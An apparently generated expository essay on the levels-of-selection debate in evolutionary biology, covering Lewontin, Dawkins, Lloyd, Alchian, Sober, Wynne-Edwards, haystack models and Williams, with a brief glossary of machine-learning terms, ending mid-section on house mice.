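# Levels of selection: how differential persistence shapes populations, and whether the same reasoning applies to trained AI systems

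## What is natural selection, and what does it mean to ask at which level it acts?

Natural selection is a change in the make-up of a population that happens because members with different heritable traits survive or reproduce at different rates. Charles Darwin described it in *On the Origin of Species* (1859), and biologists still use it to explain why living things are suited to the way they live. For example, when wolves catch more of the slow deer, more of the next generation descends from the fast ones, and the average deer gets faster. This happens because fast deer survive at a higher rate, not because speed would be good for deer in general.

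This account describes selection among individual animals. But a deer consists of cells, the cells carry genes, and the deer lives in a herd that belongs to a species. All of these can persist or die out, and all of them can multiply. Biologists and philosophers have therefore argued, most heatedly since the 1960s, about the "unit" or "level" of selection, meaning the kind of entity whose differences in success drive a given change. Some of the argument is about facts, but much of it is about what the question means.

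### Three conditions

Most discussions start from a short recipe by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's scheme down to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ in their form, physiology and behaviour (variation).
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness).
3. There is a correlation between parents and offspring in what each contributes to future generations (heritability).

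While these conditions hold, the population will evolve. Suppose a herd has 50 fast deer and 50 slow ones, and wolves kill 10 of the fast and 30 of the slow before the breeding season. That leaves 40 fast deer and 20 slow. If each survivor leaves two offspring just like itself and then dies, the new herd has 80 fast deer and 40 slow, so the share of fast deer has risen from a half to two-thirds. This would not happen if any one of the conditions were missing. If all the deer ran at the same speed, there would be no variation to select from. If the wolves caught fast and slow deer at the same rate, the shares would stay the same, chance aside. And if speed depended only on how well a deer fed as a fawn, the survivors would not pass their speed on to their offspring.

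The third principle needs a small correction. Godfrey-Smith (2007) pointed out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that the trait has to be heritable, not fitness itself. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height has no effect on reproductive success from then on. Parents and offspring don't have to resemble each other closely, but they must be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations.

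The conditions aren't specific to deer. Lewontin noted that if "population" replaces "individual", the same three principles describe how one population comes to make up a larger part of its species. The principles don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on through genes or culture. They also don't require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one strain divides faster.

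One of Lewontin's cases involved molecules rather than organisms. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with an enzyme that copies it, and added RNA as the first template. Copying errors produced mutant molecules. When the mixture also contained a substance that hinders copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to original RNA grows more than a thousandfold in 41 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both types doubled every minute, so neither had an advantage.

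Lewontin's conditions are so general that, as Bourrat notes in *Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection*, they also fit entities that have no significance beyond an observer's choice to single them out, such as half-organisms. The left halves of deer vary in speed, the faster ones leave more left halves behind, and these resemble their parents. Yet nobody thinks that selection acts on left halves in addition to deer. An entity that meets the three conditions is therefore only a candidate, and it takes further argument to show that differences among such entities drive the change.

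### Fitness: surviving and reproducing

The word "fitness" first meant something like vigour. In *The Two Faces of Fitness*, Sober (2001) describes how biologists widened it. An animal's success in avoiding predators counted as fitness in the old sense, but the peacock's tail did not seem to. Selection affects both which organisms reach adulthood and how many offspring adults have, so fitness now has two components. If *p* is the probability that an organism survives from egg to adult, and *e* is the number of offspring it can expect as an adult, its fitness is the product *pe*.

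Because survival and reproduction are multiplied, fitness is zero if either is zero, as with a trait that makes its bearer almost indestructible but sterile. Suppose ordinary stags have a 50 per cent chance of reaching adulthood, and those that do father four young on average. Their fitness is 0.5 × 4 = 2. If stags with heavier antlers survive only 40 per cent of the time but then father six, their fitness is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. Heavier antlers would therefore spread, even though more stags would die young.

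"Expected" here means an average over what might have happened, not a forecast for one animal, and even this average can mislead. In one of Sober's examples, every individual of one type always has two offspring, while individuals of a rival type either all have one or all have three in a given generation, with equal probability. Both types average two offspring, but over one poor and one good generation the steady type multiplies by 2 × 2 = 4 and the variable type by only 1 × 3 = 3. Timing also matters. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types whose members all split into two, one type after a day and the other after two days. Every individual has two offspring, but the quick type takes over because it grows by a factor of 2 per day and the slow type by only about 1.41. It is therefore safer to treat fitness as an entity's contribution to the later population, and the count of offspring as the usual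 way to estimate it. Whether unequal survival without births can count as selection is still disputed.

### What is copied and what interacts

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that genes are the units of selection in sexual species. According to *The Replicator in Retrospect* (Godfrey-Smith 2000), his main reason was that organisms and groups are as short-lived as clouds. Sexual reproduction breaks up each animal's combination of genes and forms a new one, but a short stretch of DNA can be copied through a great many generations. Dawkins called anything that is copied a replicator, and *Replication and Reproduction* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) lists the three properties he ascribed to replicators: longevity, fecundity and accurate copying.

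The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould replied in 1977 that selection cannot act directly on genes. Wolves, for example, chase whole deer. For selection to act on single genes, each gene would have to make its own separate contribution to the body, and development does not work that way.

Dawkins and Gould disagreed less than it seems, because they were mostly answering different questions. Dawkins asked what lasts long enough, in the form of copies, for selection to add up over generations, while Gould asked what the environment sorts. Dawkins wrote in 1982 that genes do not "literally face the cutting edge of natural selection", since selection acts on their effects on bodies and behaviour. Gould's argument gives no reason to think that a whole organism, such as a deer, is copied.

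In 1980 the philosopher David Hull named the two roles "replicator" and "interactor". A replicator passes on its structure directly by being copied. An interactor meets its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. When dark moths became common in sooty industrial districts, the genes for colour were the replicators and the moths were the interactors. Dawkins used the word "vehicle" for the thing that houses replicators, but he gave it less importance than Hull gave the interactor. Godfrey-Smith argues that selection doesn't need replicators, only parents and offspring that resemble each other to some degree. Sexual organisms meet this condition even though the offspring aren't copies of their parents.

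A gene in house mice shows why the distinction between replicators and interactors is useful. Lewontin reported that in males with one copy of the *t* gene, about 85 per cent of the effective sperm carry it, compared with half for an ordinary gene. Selection among sperm therefore makes *t* more common, but males with two copies are sterile, so selection among mice makes it less common. House mice also live in very small groups in which one or two males dominate. If those males happen to have two copies each, the group produces no young and dies out, along with its *t* genes. The replicator is the *t* gene throughout, while the interactors are sperm, mice and groups of mice, and how common *t* is in the species depends on selection at all three levels. Okasha (2009) argues in *Units and levels of selection* that looking at evolution from the gene's point of view does not settle the question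 of levels, because selection at any level ultimately makes some genes more common than others.

### Lloyd's four questions

The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd found that two roles were too few to clarify the debates over groups and species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) sets out her four questions, which can be illustrated with the deer example.

| Question | Lloyd's term | In the case of the deer |
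|---|---|---|
| What does the environment sort, as a whole? | Interactor | The individual deer |
| What passes on its structure? | Replicator, or more broadly "reproducer" | Genes that affect speed |
| What has the adaptations? | Manifestor of adaptation | The individual deer, if selection has reshaped its legs or lungs |
| What benefits in the long run? | Beneficiary | The lineages of genes, according to Dawkins |

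By Lloyd's test, a larger entity such as a herd is an interactor only if one of its traits affects success in a way that cannot be reduced to interactions at lower levels. A herd with many fast deer will lose fewer animals than a herd with few, but if the speed of each deer explains the whole difference, the herd is not an interactor.

The question about adaptations is also ambiguous, because biologists define the word in two ways. Some call any trait that selection has favoured an adaptation. Others keep the word for traits that selection has built up over many rounds into something new. The moths' dark colour meets only the looser definition, because dark moths already existed and selection made them more common. The beaks of Darwin's finches meet the stricter, engineering definition, because cumulative selection produced new shapes, each suited to particular seeds. Treating the question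 about adaptations as the same as the question about interactors causes much confusion. Selection between groups could change a population a great deal without producing a feature that looks designed for the good of the group, so a biologist who searches for such features and finds none has not shown that groups play no part in selection.

The fourth question, about who ultimately benefits from selection, is the shakiest. Lloyd thinks it was the one Dawkins really cared about. He concluded that adaptations exist for the good of replicators because only replicators survive the process in the long run. Godfrey-Smith objects that talk of an "ultimate" beneficiary is only a metaphor. He argues that there are facts about which entities a trait helped to survive and multiply, but no extra fact about whom it was all for. The objection seems right, since it is hard to think of an observation that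 could decide between rival ultimate beneficiaries. Evidence can, however, bear on whether selection acts on groups as well as on their members, because that is a question about interactors.

### Altruism

Altruism turned the level question from a matter of classification into a real problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* says that an organism behaves altruistically when it lowers its own expected number of offspring and raises that of others. Motives are irrelevant to this definition, so helping a neighbour out of kindness doesn't count unless it reduces the helper's expected number of offspring. Sterile worker ants are the extreme case, whether or not they have motives. They feed the larvae, tend the queen and guard the nest, and leave no offspring.

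Alarm calls in vervet monkeys are a milder example of altruism. A monkey that calls when it notices a predator warns the others but draws attention to itself, while a quiet monkey hears the others' warnings without taking that risk. Within any one troop, other things being equal, the quiet monkeys should leave more offspring, and calling should die out. So if selection acted only between individuals in the same troop, altruism by definition could not evolve.

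Yet monkeys do give these calls. One explanation is that the calls are not altruistic, because the caller gains something that observers have missed. Another is that calling succeeds at a different level. Darwin suggested in 1871 that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for one another would defeat other tribes, and a troop with many callers might likewise outlast a troop with few. This is group selection, an idea that most biologists gave up in the 1960s and some have since revived. Many theorists prefer kin selection, in which the monkeys that hear the call may be the caller's relatives and are therefore likely to carry the same genes, so a gene for calling can spread even though the caller has fewer offspring. Both theories explain calling partly by its effects on other monkeys.

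### Trained systems

Reasoning about selection in AI systems requires a few terms from machine learning. A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs, such as text, into outputs. Its behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. The loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent trains a model by calculating how a slight change in each parameter would alter the loss, moving all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces it most, and repeating this many times. In reinforcement learning, the model takes actions and receives a score, called the reward, and training makes actions followed by high rewards more likely and those followed by low rewards less likely. In the simplest case, training alters a single model throughout instead of selecting one from a population of rivals.

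## How can selection bring about an outcome that no individual aims at?

A group can change because its members change, or because some leave while others stay. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the difference with a classroom in which every child reads at third-grade level. One explanation would describe how each child learned to read. But if the school admitted only children who already read at that level, the admission rule explains why the room contains no weaker readers, even though no child learned to read because of it. The children need not have wanted a room full of equal readers, or even have known about the rule.

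### Members that change and members that remain

Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, call an explanation "transformational" or "developmental" if the whole changes because each element goes through a similar change. The stars as a whole evolve because every star passes through the same stages, ending as a red giant and then a white dwarf. Likewise, in Lamarck's theory of evolution, which came before Darwin's, giraffes as a species grew longer necks because each giraffe stretched towards the treetops and passed on its longer neck to its offspring. Lewontin gave another example in The New York Review of Books, the Harvard class of 1950, which was getting greyer and flabbier because each of its members was.

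Darwin's explanation is "variational". The members of a population differ from the start, and the population changes because the proportions of the types change. Houseflies became resistant to the insecticide DDT in this way. Some flies already had mutations that made them less sensitive to it, and they survived the spraying and bred while the sensitive flies died. No fly had to learn to tolerate the poison. Lewontin stresses that the variation has to arise independently of its usefulness. Biologists call mutations random in this sense, although mutations do have causes.

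The same observation can fit either explanation. Suppose the average number of eye facets in a fruit-fly population falls from one year to the next. Levins and Lewontin report that ordinary flies develop about 1,100 facets at 15°C but 750 at 30°C, so a hot summer could lower the average without any selection. Flies with a mutation called Ultrabar have about 100 facets, so the average would also fall if that mutation spread. To find out which had happened, a biologist could raise flies from both years at the same temperature. If the difference disappeared, the weather would be the likely cause.

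### A worked example

Take 10,000 objects of a sturdy type and 10,000 of a fragile type. They don't reproduce, and they don't change. In each period, a sturdy object survives with probability 0.9 and a fragile one with probability 0.8. The expected numbers are:

| Periods | Sturdy | Fragile | Sturdy share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 9,000 | 8,000 | 53% |
| 5 | 5,905 | 3,277 | 64% |
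| 10 | 3,487 | 1,074 | 76% |
| 20 | 1,216 | 115 | 91% |

The ratio of sturdy to fragile objects grows by a factor of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 each period, or about 10.5 over 20 periods. More generally, if two types start equally common and survive each period with probabilities *a* and *b*, the first type's expected share of the survivors after *n* periods is about *aⁿ*/(*aⁿ* + *bⁿ*).

The average survival probability of the remaining objects rises from 0.85 to about 0.89. Each survivor is exactly as sturdy as it was at the beginning, though someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the objects had toughened with age. If survivors could also change in ways that made them last longer, a developmental process would operate alongside the sorting.

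### Firms that look rational

Levins and Lewontin thought the evolution of living things was the only known historical process with the variational form. That seems too strong, because an economist had described markets in much the same way more than thirty years earlier.

Economics textbooks usually assume that firms maximise their profits. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian argued that a firm facing an uncertain future cannot follow the rule "maximise profit". Each action has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges overlap. If one action has a higher average profit but also a greater risk of a large loss, the rule does not determine which to choose. Alchian nevertheless thought that economists could keep using most of their tools, because firms that make losses disappear, leaving the profitable ones, whatever reasoning their managers used.

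To show how much sorting could do without any reasoning, Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might call them wise, although they were merely lucky. Alchian wrote that survivors may seem to have adapted themselves to the environment when in truth "the environment has adopted them". If someone moves the petrol to another road, some of the stranded travellers can start again, and the pattern of traffic changes without anybody changing route.

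Suppose wages rise, and every businessman tells a survey that he does not adjust his workforce in response. Alchian argued that an economist can still predict that firms will on average use less labour relative to machinery. Firms that already used relatively little labour now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. The prediction is about the make-up of the surviving firms, so it could be right even if no firm changed its methods.

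He used the random travellers as an extreme case to show that an orderly result does not require foresight. He believed that real firms copy successful firms and try new things rather than act at random, and he compared imitation to heredity and innovation to mutation.

Economists have used Alchian's argument for opposite purposes. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists welcome his article as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit. The argument supports that assumption only weakly, because in Alchian's account a firm needs a positive profit to survive, not the highest possible one. A firm can also outdo its competitors without maximising profit, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners are loafing.

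A firm may also survive for a long time through luck, so its age does not show that it is well run. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Nobody can judge how likely it is that a century-old business survived by luck without knowing how many businesses started out and what risks they took.

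### Does selection explain why an individual has its traits?

The admission rule explains why everybody in Sober's classroom reads at third-grade level, but not why any particular child does. Each child could read at that level before she applied, and would have read just as well if the school had turned her away. Sober claimed that natural selection has the same limitation. On his view, as *What selection can and cannot explain* (Helgeson 2013) describes it, selection cannot explain why an organism has the traits it does rather than that same organism having different ones. Philosophers call this the Negative View, and the opposing position the Positive View.

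The philosopher Karen Neander objected that natural selection, unlike a school's admissions office, is cumulative. Suppose a complex organ requires two mutations, and the second occurs in one birth per million, or about once a generation in a population with a million births per generation. If only one newborn in a million has the first mutation, the second will occur in such an animal about once in a million generations. But if selection has already spread the first mutation to everyone, the two will occur together about once a generation. Selection therefore affects which combinations arise, and Neander concluded that it helps to explain why individuals have them.

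Defenders of the Negative View can accept much of this. They agree that selection may explain why a complex trait arises in a population, but they deny that it explains why a particular animal has the trait. Sober's 1995 reply, quoted by Birch (2012) in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, illustrates the difference with a restaurant. Sober's sweet tooth explains why the waiter brings him a dessert, but not why the dessert is cake rather than ice cream. Similarly, selection can explain why a parent had two offspring while its rival had none. But those offspring inherited their traits from their own parent, so they would have had the same traits if the rival had bred too.

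Some critics answered that under different selection, the same animal might have been born to different parents and inherited different traits. Joel Pust pointed out that Sober's argument depends on assuming that an organism could not have had other parents, a view philosophers call origin essentialism. Mohan Matthen replied that population genetics does not need this assumption. Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, argues that the critics must do more than drop it. They would also have to specify which animals with other parents count as the same individual, and show that a change in selection would bring such an animal about. Helgeson, in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, also thinks that both sides need a theory of what makes an individual the same individual.

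Birch accepted the assumption about parents and looked for the mistake elsewhere. He worried about what the Negative View would leave unexplained. A biologist could know everything about how a chameleon grows its sticky tongue and gripping claws and still be amazed that it hatches, climbs a tree and catches an insect. The chameleon's development does not explain why it suits its surroundings so well, and if selection does not either, it seems that nothing does.

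Birch argued that the Negative View relies on a faulty test. Under that test, selection for dark colour explains why a moth is dark rather than pale only if the same moth would have been pale under the opposite selection. He gave the example of a train journey from London to Paris that is cancelled because there are leaves on the line and the drivers are on strike. Removing either obstacle alone would not have got him to Paris, so the test implies that neither explains why he is still in London, but both plainly do.

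He preferred a procedure from the philosopher Michael Strevens, which is to work out the most plausible story in which the other outcome happens and see which events in it differ from the real ones. In any plausible story where a particular bat has feathers instead of fur, selection on its ancestors must have been different, because otherwise the forms between fur and feathers would have died out. So selection is part of the reason the bat has fur.

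According to Witteveen, this confuses the question of why the bat exists with the question of why it has fur rather than feathers. The second question assumes that the bat exists. Different selection on its ancestors could affect whether their line survived long enough to produce the bat, but given that it was born, mutation, inheritance and development determine what covers its skin. On this view, selection in Birch's story only ensures that the bat exists.

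Witteveen's reply succeeds if the question is as narrow as Sober made it, namely why this particular animal is not a badly adapted one. But people who marvel at a chameleon usually want to know how such a well-adapted animal came to exist at all, and both sides agree that selection helps to explain that. The dispute over the narrow question also depends on reproduction, so the critics' arguments don't apply to the example with the sturdy and fragile objects, where there are no births. In that example, unequal survival explains why 91 per cent of the survivors are sturdy, but not why any particular survivor is sturdy.

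### Selection of and selection for

Even when selection clearly explains a change in a population, it can be unclear which trait made the difference. Sober used a child's toy to separate two ways of describing what happens. The toy is a closed tube containing shelves with holes that get smaller from one shelf to the next one down. The balls inside come in different sizes, and all the balls of one size have the same colour. When a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, reach the bottom.

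The balls that ended up at the bottom were both small and green, so there was selection *of* small balls and selection *of* green balls. But there was selection *for* small size only, since the balls got through because they were small and their colour made no difference. "Selection for" refers to the trait that caused the success, while "selection of" also covers the traits that came along with it.

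Lewontin's example of red blood shows the same thing in animals. Selection presumably favoured haemoglobin because it carries oxygen. Haemoglobin is also red, so red blood spread with it. There was selection of red blood but, as far as anyone knows, no selection for redness. A gene can also spread because it is on the same chromosome as a useful one. A biologist who assumes that every common trait was useful will therefore credit some traits with purposes they never had. The same caution applies to Alchian's firms. A market that sorts firms by profit favours motives only so far as they affect profits or accompany something that does.

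The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that biologists were entitled to this distinction. In *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, in the London Review of Books, he argued that the theory of natural selection needs environments to select both creatures and traits, and that it may not be able to do both. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, traces the difficulty to a feature of the phrase "selection for". In the toy, "small" and "green" apply to the same balls, yet replacing one word with the other turns a true statement about "selection for" into a false one. If two traits always occur together, it can seem that only a mind could tell them apart, and so that an environment could not.

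But the toy has no mind either, and size is still the cause of the sorting, because a hole stops a large ball of any colour. We could check this by painting some of the large balls green and shaking the tube again. Such a test may be hard to run on animals when two traits always occur together in nature. Biologists may then not know which trait mattered, but that wouldn't show that neither was the cause.

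### Limits

Selection can only work with variants that exist. In the example with two types, the average survival probability can approach 0.9 but never exceed it, because no object does better than that. If none of Alchian's travellers had picked the road with petrol, all of them would have come to a halt. Similarly, a highly profitable method will not spread if no firm tries it. Alchian therefore separated the chance that a type of behaviour appears from the chance that it then survives.

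Sorting also takes time and depletes the population. Suppose only 1,000 objects in a million are sturdy at the start, with the same survival probabilities as before. The sturdy type then takes about 59 periods to become as common as the fragile one, and by then only about four objects are left, two of each type. Populations that breed can avoid this depletion because the survivors' offspring replace the dead. Selection can then continue for thousands of generations, and new mutations can supply further variants.

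Finally, selection has no foresight. Alchian compared a firm that improves by trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. By always crawling upwards, it can reach the top of the rock it is on, but it might have to climb down first to reach the top of the mound. Natural selection similarly tends to remove a variant that does worse now, even if its descendants could have done much better. The mutations that let some flies survive DDT arose by chance, not because spraying was coming, and without them the spraying might have wiped out the flies.

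What counts as success can also change during selection. Levins and Lewontin objected to the idea that organisms solve fixed problems posed by their environment, because organisms also change that environment. If enough travellers took the one road with petrol, its stations might run out and leave them stranded.

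## Why did most biologists give up explaining traits by the good of the group?

A population that eats its food faster than the food grows back will run short, yet most animals don't exhaust their food supply. In the first half of the twentieth century, biologists often explained such facts by the good of the group or the species. They thought, for example, that pecking orders existed because they minimized wasteful fights. Few asked how such a habit could have spread. In 1962 the zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards proposed an answer, and within a few years most of his colleagues had rejected it.

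### Animals that hold back

In *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour*, Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own numbers before food runs short. His reasoning resembles the case against overfishing. A fleet that takes too many fish this year leaves too few to breed, so it catches less in later years. Similarly, a moor may be able to feed more animals today than it can feed year after year. Starvation comes too late to prevent the damage, because by then the animals have already eaten into next year's supply.

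Wynne-Edwards thought that social behaviour limited population growth before food ran out. In his view, animals compete for substitutes for food, such as a territory or a high rank, and the losers don't breed. Mass gatherings, such as the flights of starlings before they roost, let the animals sense how crowded they are, and in crowded years more of them refrain from breeding. He called these gatherings "epideictic displays", from a Greek word that, according to *The Functions of Communal Displays* (1963), suggests presenting a sample.

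An animal that limits its own breeding has fewer offspring than it could, so selection between individuals should work against restraint. Wynne-Edwards accepted this and appealed to group selection. He argued that local populations without customs that limit breeding would exhaust their food and die out, and that restrained populations would spread into the empty ground. In *Population Control in Animals*, Wynne-Edwards (1964) gave this as the reason most species' numbers stay fairly constant.

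Wynne-Edwards had evidence that some animals refrain from breeding. Egerton's *History of Ecological Sciences, Part 55* reports that he noticed this in fulmars, a kind of seabird, on an expedition to northern Labrador. Some were old enough to breed but did not. Many other birds breed only if they hold a territory. Male red grouse on Scottish moors, for instance, compete for territories in autumn, and the losers go without mates.

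But these observations don't show why the behaviour evolved. Maynard Smith (1964), in *Group Selection and Kin Selection*, agreed that behaviour was important in regulating animal numbers and questioned only whether group selection had produced it. According to Egerton, Maynard Smith argued that territorial behaviour could limit the number of nests and still have evolved through its advantages to individuals. A bird that wins a territory gains food and a nest site, while a bird that loses may have no better option than to wait. Ecologists went on to study red grouse for decades. According to *Insights into population ecology from long-term studies of red grouse* (2014), they mainly wanted to know how far the birds' behaviour, as opposed to climate, food shortage and parasites, causes the cycles in their numbers. Even if behaviour were the whole cause, it could still have spread because it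 benefited the winners.

### Lack and the number of eggs

In 1947 the ornithologist David Lack explained apparent restraint in egg-laying without appealing to the good of the group. He proposed that selection favours the clutch size from which the most young survive, which is often smaller than the largest clutch a bird could lay. Suppose chicks in larger broods get less food, so that each has a 50 per cent chance of surviving in a brood of six, 45 per cent in a brood of eight and 30 per cent in a brood of ten. On average, 3, 3.6 and 3 chicks survive. Laying eight eggs is therefore best for the bird itself, even if it could lay ten.

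Lack's account also explains why birds might lay fewer eggs when they are crowded. With less food per family, the best brood size might be six instead of eight. *Adaptive Density Dependence of Avian Clutch Size* (Both, Tinbergen and Visser) notes that birds' average clutch is often smaller in years of high density, partly because individual birds adjust how many eggs they lay. Wynne-Edwards would have predicted the same, so we can't use this pattern to choose between the two accounts. A better test is to compare birds in the same population. If most birds are holding back for the group, those that lay more than average should have more surviving young, whereas on Lack's account they should have fewer.

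One such comparison was awkward for Lack. A McGraw Hill textbook describes records from 4,489 great tit nests near Oxford, where the average clutch was about eight eggs but clutches of twelve produced the most survivors. Large broods may wear out the parents, who then die sooner, but *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival*, a meta-analysis across birds, did not find this effect. Another possibility is that large clutches fail badly in poor years, and variable success slows a type's long-run growth.

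Lack's simple rule therefore needs amending, but the great tit data don't confirm Wynne-Edwards's theory. His theory also requires restrained populations to outlast unrestrained ones, which egg counts from one wood can't test.

### Subversion from within

The most serious objection to Wynne-Edwards is that birds that don't restrain their breeding will outbreed those that do within the same group. Suppose 99 birds in a group limit their breeding and one, because of a mutation, does not. If its type leaves 20 per cent more surviving young per generation than the others, the ratio of unrestrained to restrained birds grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. After about 25 generations half the group is unrestrained, and after 50 generations 99 per cent is. Food may be running out by then, but the shortage hurts both types, so it doesn't bring restraint back. Dawkins later called this process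 "subversion from within".

Wynne-Edwards needed the extinction of groups to offset the loss of restraint within them. But individuals breed every season, while a whole group may take many generations to die out, and colonists then have to found a new one. If groups last for 50 generations in this example, nearly all of them will have lost their restraint long before they die out.

Migration makes this worse, because one unrestrained bird that joins a restrained group can start the same process there. Maynard Smith later compared groups with unrestrained members to infected ones. If each infected group infects more than one healthy group before it dies out, restraint will disappear from the species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had concluded by 1976 that group selection works best when groups are small, few animals migrate and infected groups die out quickly.

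Some biologists have replied that this argument misrepresents Wynne-Edwards. Gregory Pollock complained in 1989 that the critics assumed separate groups, whereas Wynne-Edwards wrote about continuous populations in which animals stay near their birthplace. Histories of Ecology (2012) answers that Maynard Smith never claimed Wynne-Edwards had described separate groups. He argued that restraint would need them, because otherwise cheats would get in everywhere. If that is right, restraint is even harder to explain in the continuous populations Pollock described.

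### Mice in haystacks

Maynard Smith's 1964 paper also contained a model of how group selection might work. He imagined mice that live only in haystacks. One mated female settles in each haystack, and her descendants breed there for several generations. Then all the mice leave, and mated females settle in new haystacks. The mice are either docile or aggressive. Aggressive mice do better than docile ones in the same haystack, but a haystack with only docile mice sends out more mice than one with aggressive mice.

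Maynard Smith assumed that if the founding pair brought even one copy of the aggressive gene, no docile genes would be left by the time the mice dispersed. A haystack therefore ends up wholly docile if both founders were docile, and wholly aggressive otherwise.

Suppose that all the females mate at random after leaving, and that a docile haystack sends out three times as many mice as an aggressive one. If 10 per cent of the mice are docile, only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the new haystacks have two docile founders. These supply 3 per cent of the next dispersers, so docility declines. If 60 per cent of the mice are docile, 36 per cent of the haystacks have two docile founders and supply 63 per cent of the dispersers, so docility spreads. The threshold is 50 per cent. More generally, if a docile haystack sends out *k* times as many mice, docility spreads only when *k* is greater than 2 and the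 docile share is above 1/(*k* − 1).

A rare gene for docility therefore can't spread under these conditions, however useful docility would be once it was common. It could spread if enough females mated inside their own haystack before leaving, because docile females would then have docile mates.

David Sloan Wilson, a biologist who has long defended group selection, objects that the assumption about mixed haystacks determined the result in advance. He points out in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 9* that this assumption puts the docile gene at the greatest possible disadvantage within groups. With a smaller disadvantage, some docile mice would survive in mixed haystacks and share in the output of the more docile haystacks.

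Taylor and Wilson (1988), in *A Mathematical Model for Altruism in Haystacks*, worked out what happens without this assumption. Their model uses a number for how genetically alike two mice in a haystack are, from 0 if they are no more alike than mice in general to 1 if they are identical. Under Hamilton's rule, an altruistic act can spread if its benefit to others, multiplied by this number, exceeds the loss to the actor. For the young of a single unrelated pair the number is 0.5, so the benefit must be more than twice the loss.

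If the descendants stay in the haystack and the group remains small, chance removes some of the founders' genes and the mice become more alike. In Taylor and Wilson's calculations for groups of 20, the number rose from 0.5 to 0.66 when the mice stayed for ten generations, and to 0.96 when they stayed for eighty. Altruism can then spread even if its benefit is only slightly larger than the altruist's loss. A long stay therefore helps altruism in this model, whereas in Maynard Smith's model it eliminates docility from any mixed haystack.

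These figures apply only if the costs and benefits are so small that chance changes the groups faster than selection does, and only to altruistic acts just before the mice disperse. When the groups grew instead of staying at a fixed size, the number remained around 0.55. Maynard Smith had thus shown that group selection fails against an overwhelming disadvantage within groups. Biologists have to observe real animals to learn how large that disadvantage is.

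The model nevertheless fitted what other leading biologists already thought. Maynard Smith recalled in a Web of Stories interview that he, Lack, Niko Tinbergen and Arthur Cain had agreed in a discussion in Oxford that Wynne-Edwards was wrong. They also agreed that William Hamilton's work on altruism between relatives was right and needed a separate name, and the term "kin selection" came out of that conversation.

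### Williams and the burden of proof

George Williams, an American biologist, made the most general case against explaining traits by group benefit in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). He argued that a useful effect is not enough to make something an adaptation. A fox that walks through deep snow to a henhouse leaves a path that makes its next trip easier, but that doesn't show its paws evolved to pack down snow. Likewise, a deer herd's low losses to wolves may be only a by-product of each deer's speed.

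Williams therefore wanted biologists to assign an adaptation to no higher level than the evidence required. He said they should "assume the adequacy of the simplest form of natural selection" unless that theory clearly failed. The simplest form, for him, was selection between alternative versions of a gene.

He used sex ratios to test for group adaptation. One male can fertilise many females, so a group grows fastest if most of its members are female. If each female has four young, a group of 10 males and 90 females produces 360 young, while a group of 50 males and 50 females produces 200. Selection for the good of the group should therefore favour a large majority of females.

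Selection between individuals instead favors a more equal sex ratio. Each of the 360 young has one father and one mother, so the average male has 36 young and the average female has four. A mother can therefore expect nine times as many grandchildren from a son as from a daughter. If sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, mothers who produce extra sons leave more descendants until the sexes are about equally common. Williams found roughly equal numbers of males and females in the species with good data, and he took this as evidence against group adaptation.

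The test was good because the two explanations predicted different sex ratios, but Williams had looked at too few kinds of animals. In 1967 Hamilton described insects and mites with a large majority of females. In some tiny wasps, for example, brothers mate with their sisters before the females disperse, so extra sons would mostly compete with one another. Broods with more daughters also send out more founders, much as haystacks of docile mice do. Williams himself wrote in 1992 that only selection between groups could favour such a majority.

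Lloyd also found a problem with Williams's rule about evidence. Biologists who assume the simplest explanation until evidence contradicts it may never collect that evidence. Her example was the myxoma virus, which Australians introduced to kill rabbits and which became less deadly over the years. The viruses in one rabbit form a group, and a group that kills its rabbit quickly has less time to spread. Some biologists attributed the change to selection between these groups, and others to selection between individual viruses. But nobody knew whether the viruses in a typical rabbit were all of one type or a mixture, so nobody could separate the two effects. Williams wrote in 1990 that her analysis made "more sense than any other I have seen".

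### Extinction among house mice

Even in 1966, Williams accepted one case of group selection, the *t* gene in house mice, which is favoured among sperm but makes males with two copies sterile. A short calculation shows how common the gene would be if selection acted only on sperm and individual mice.

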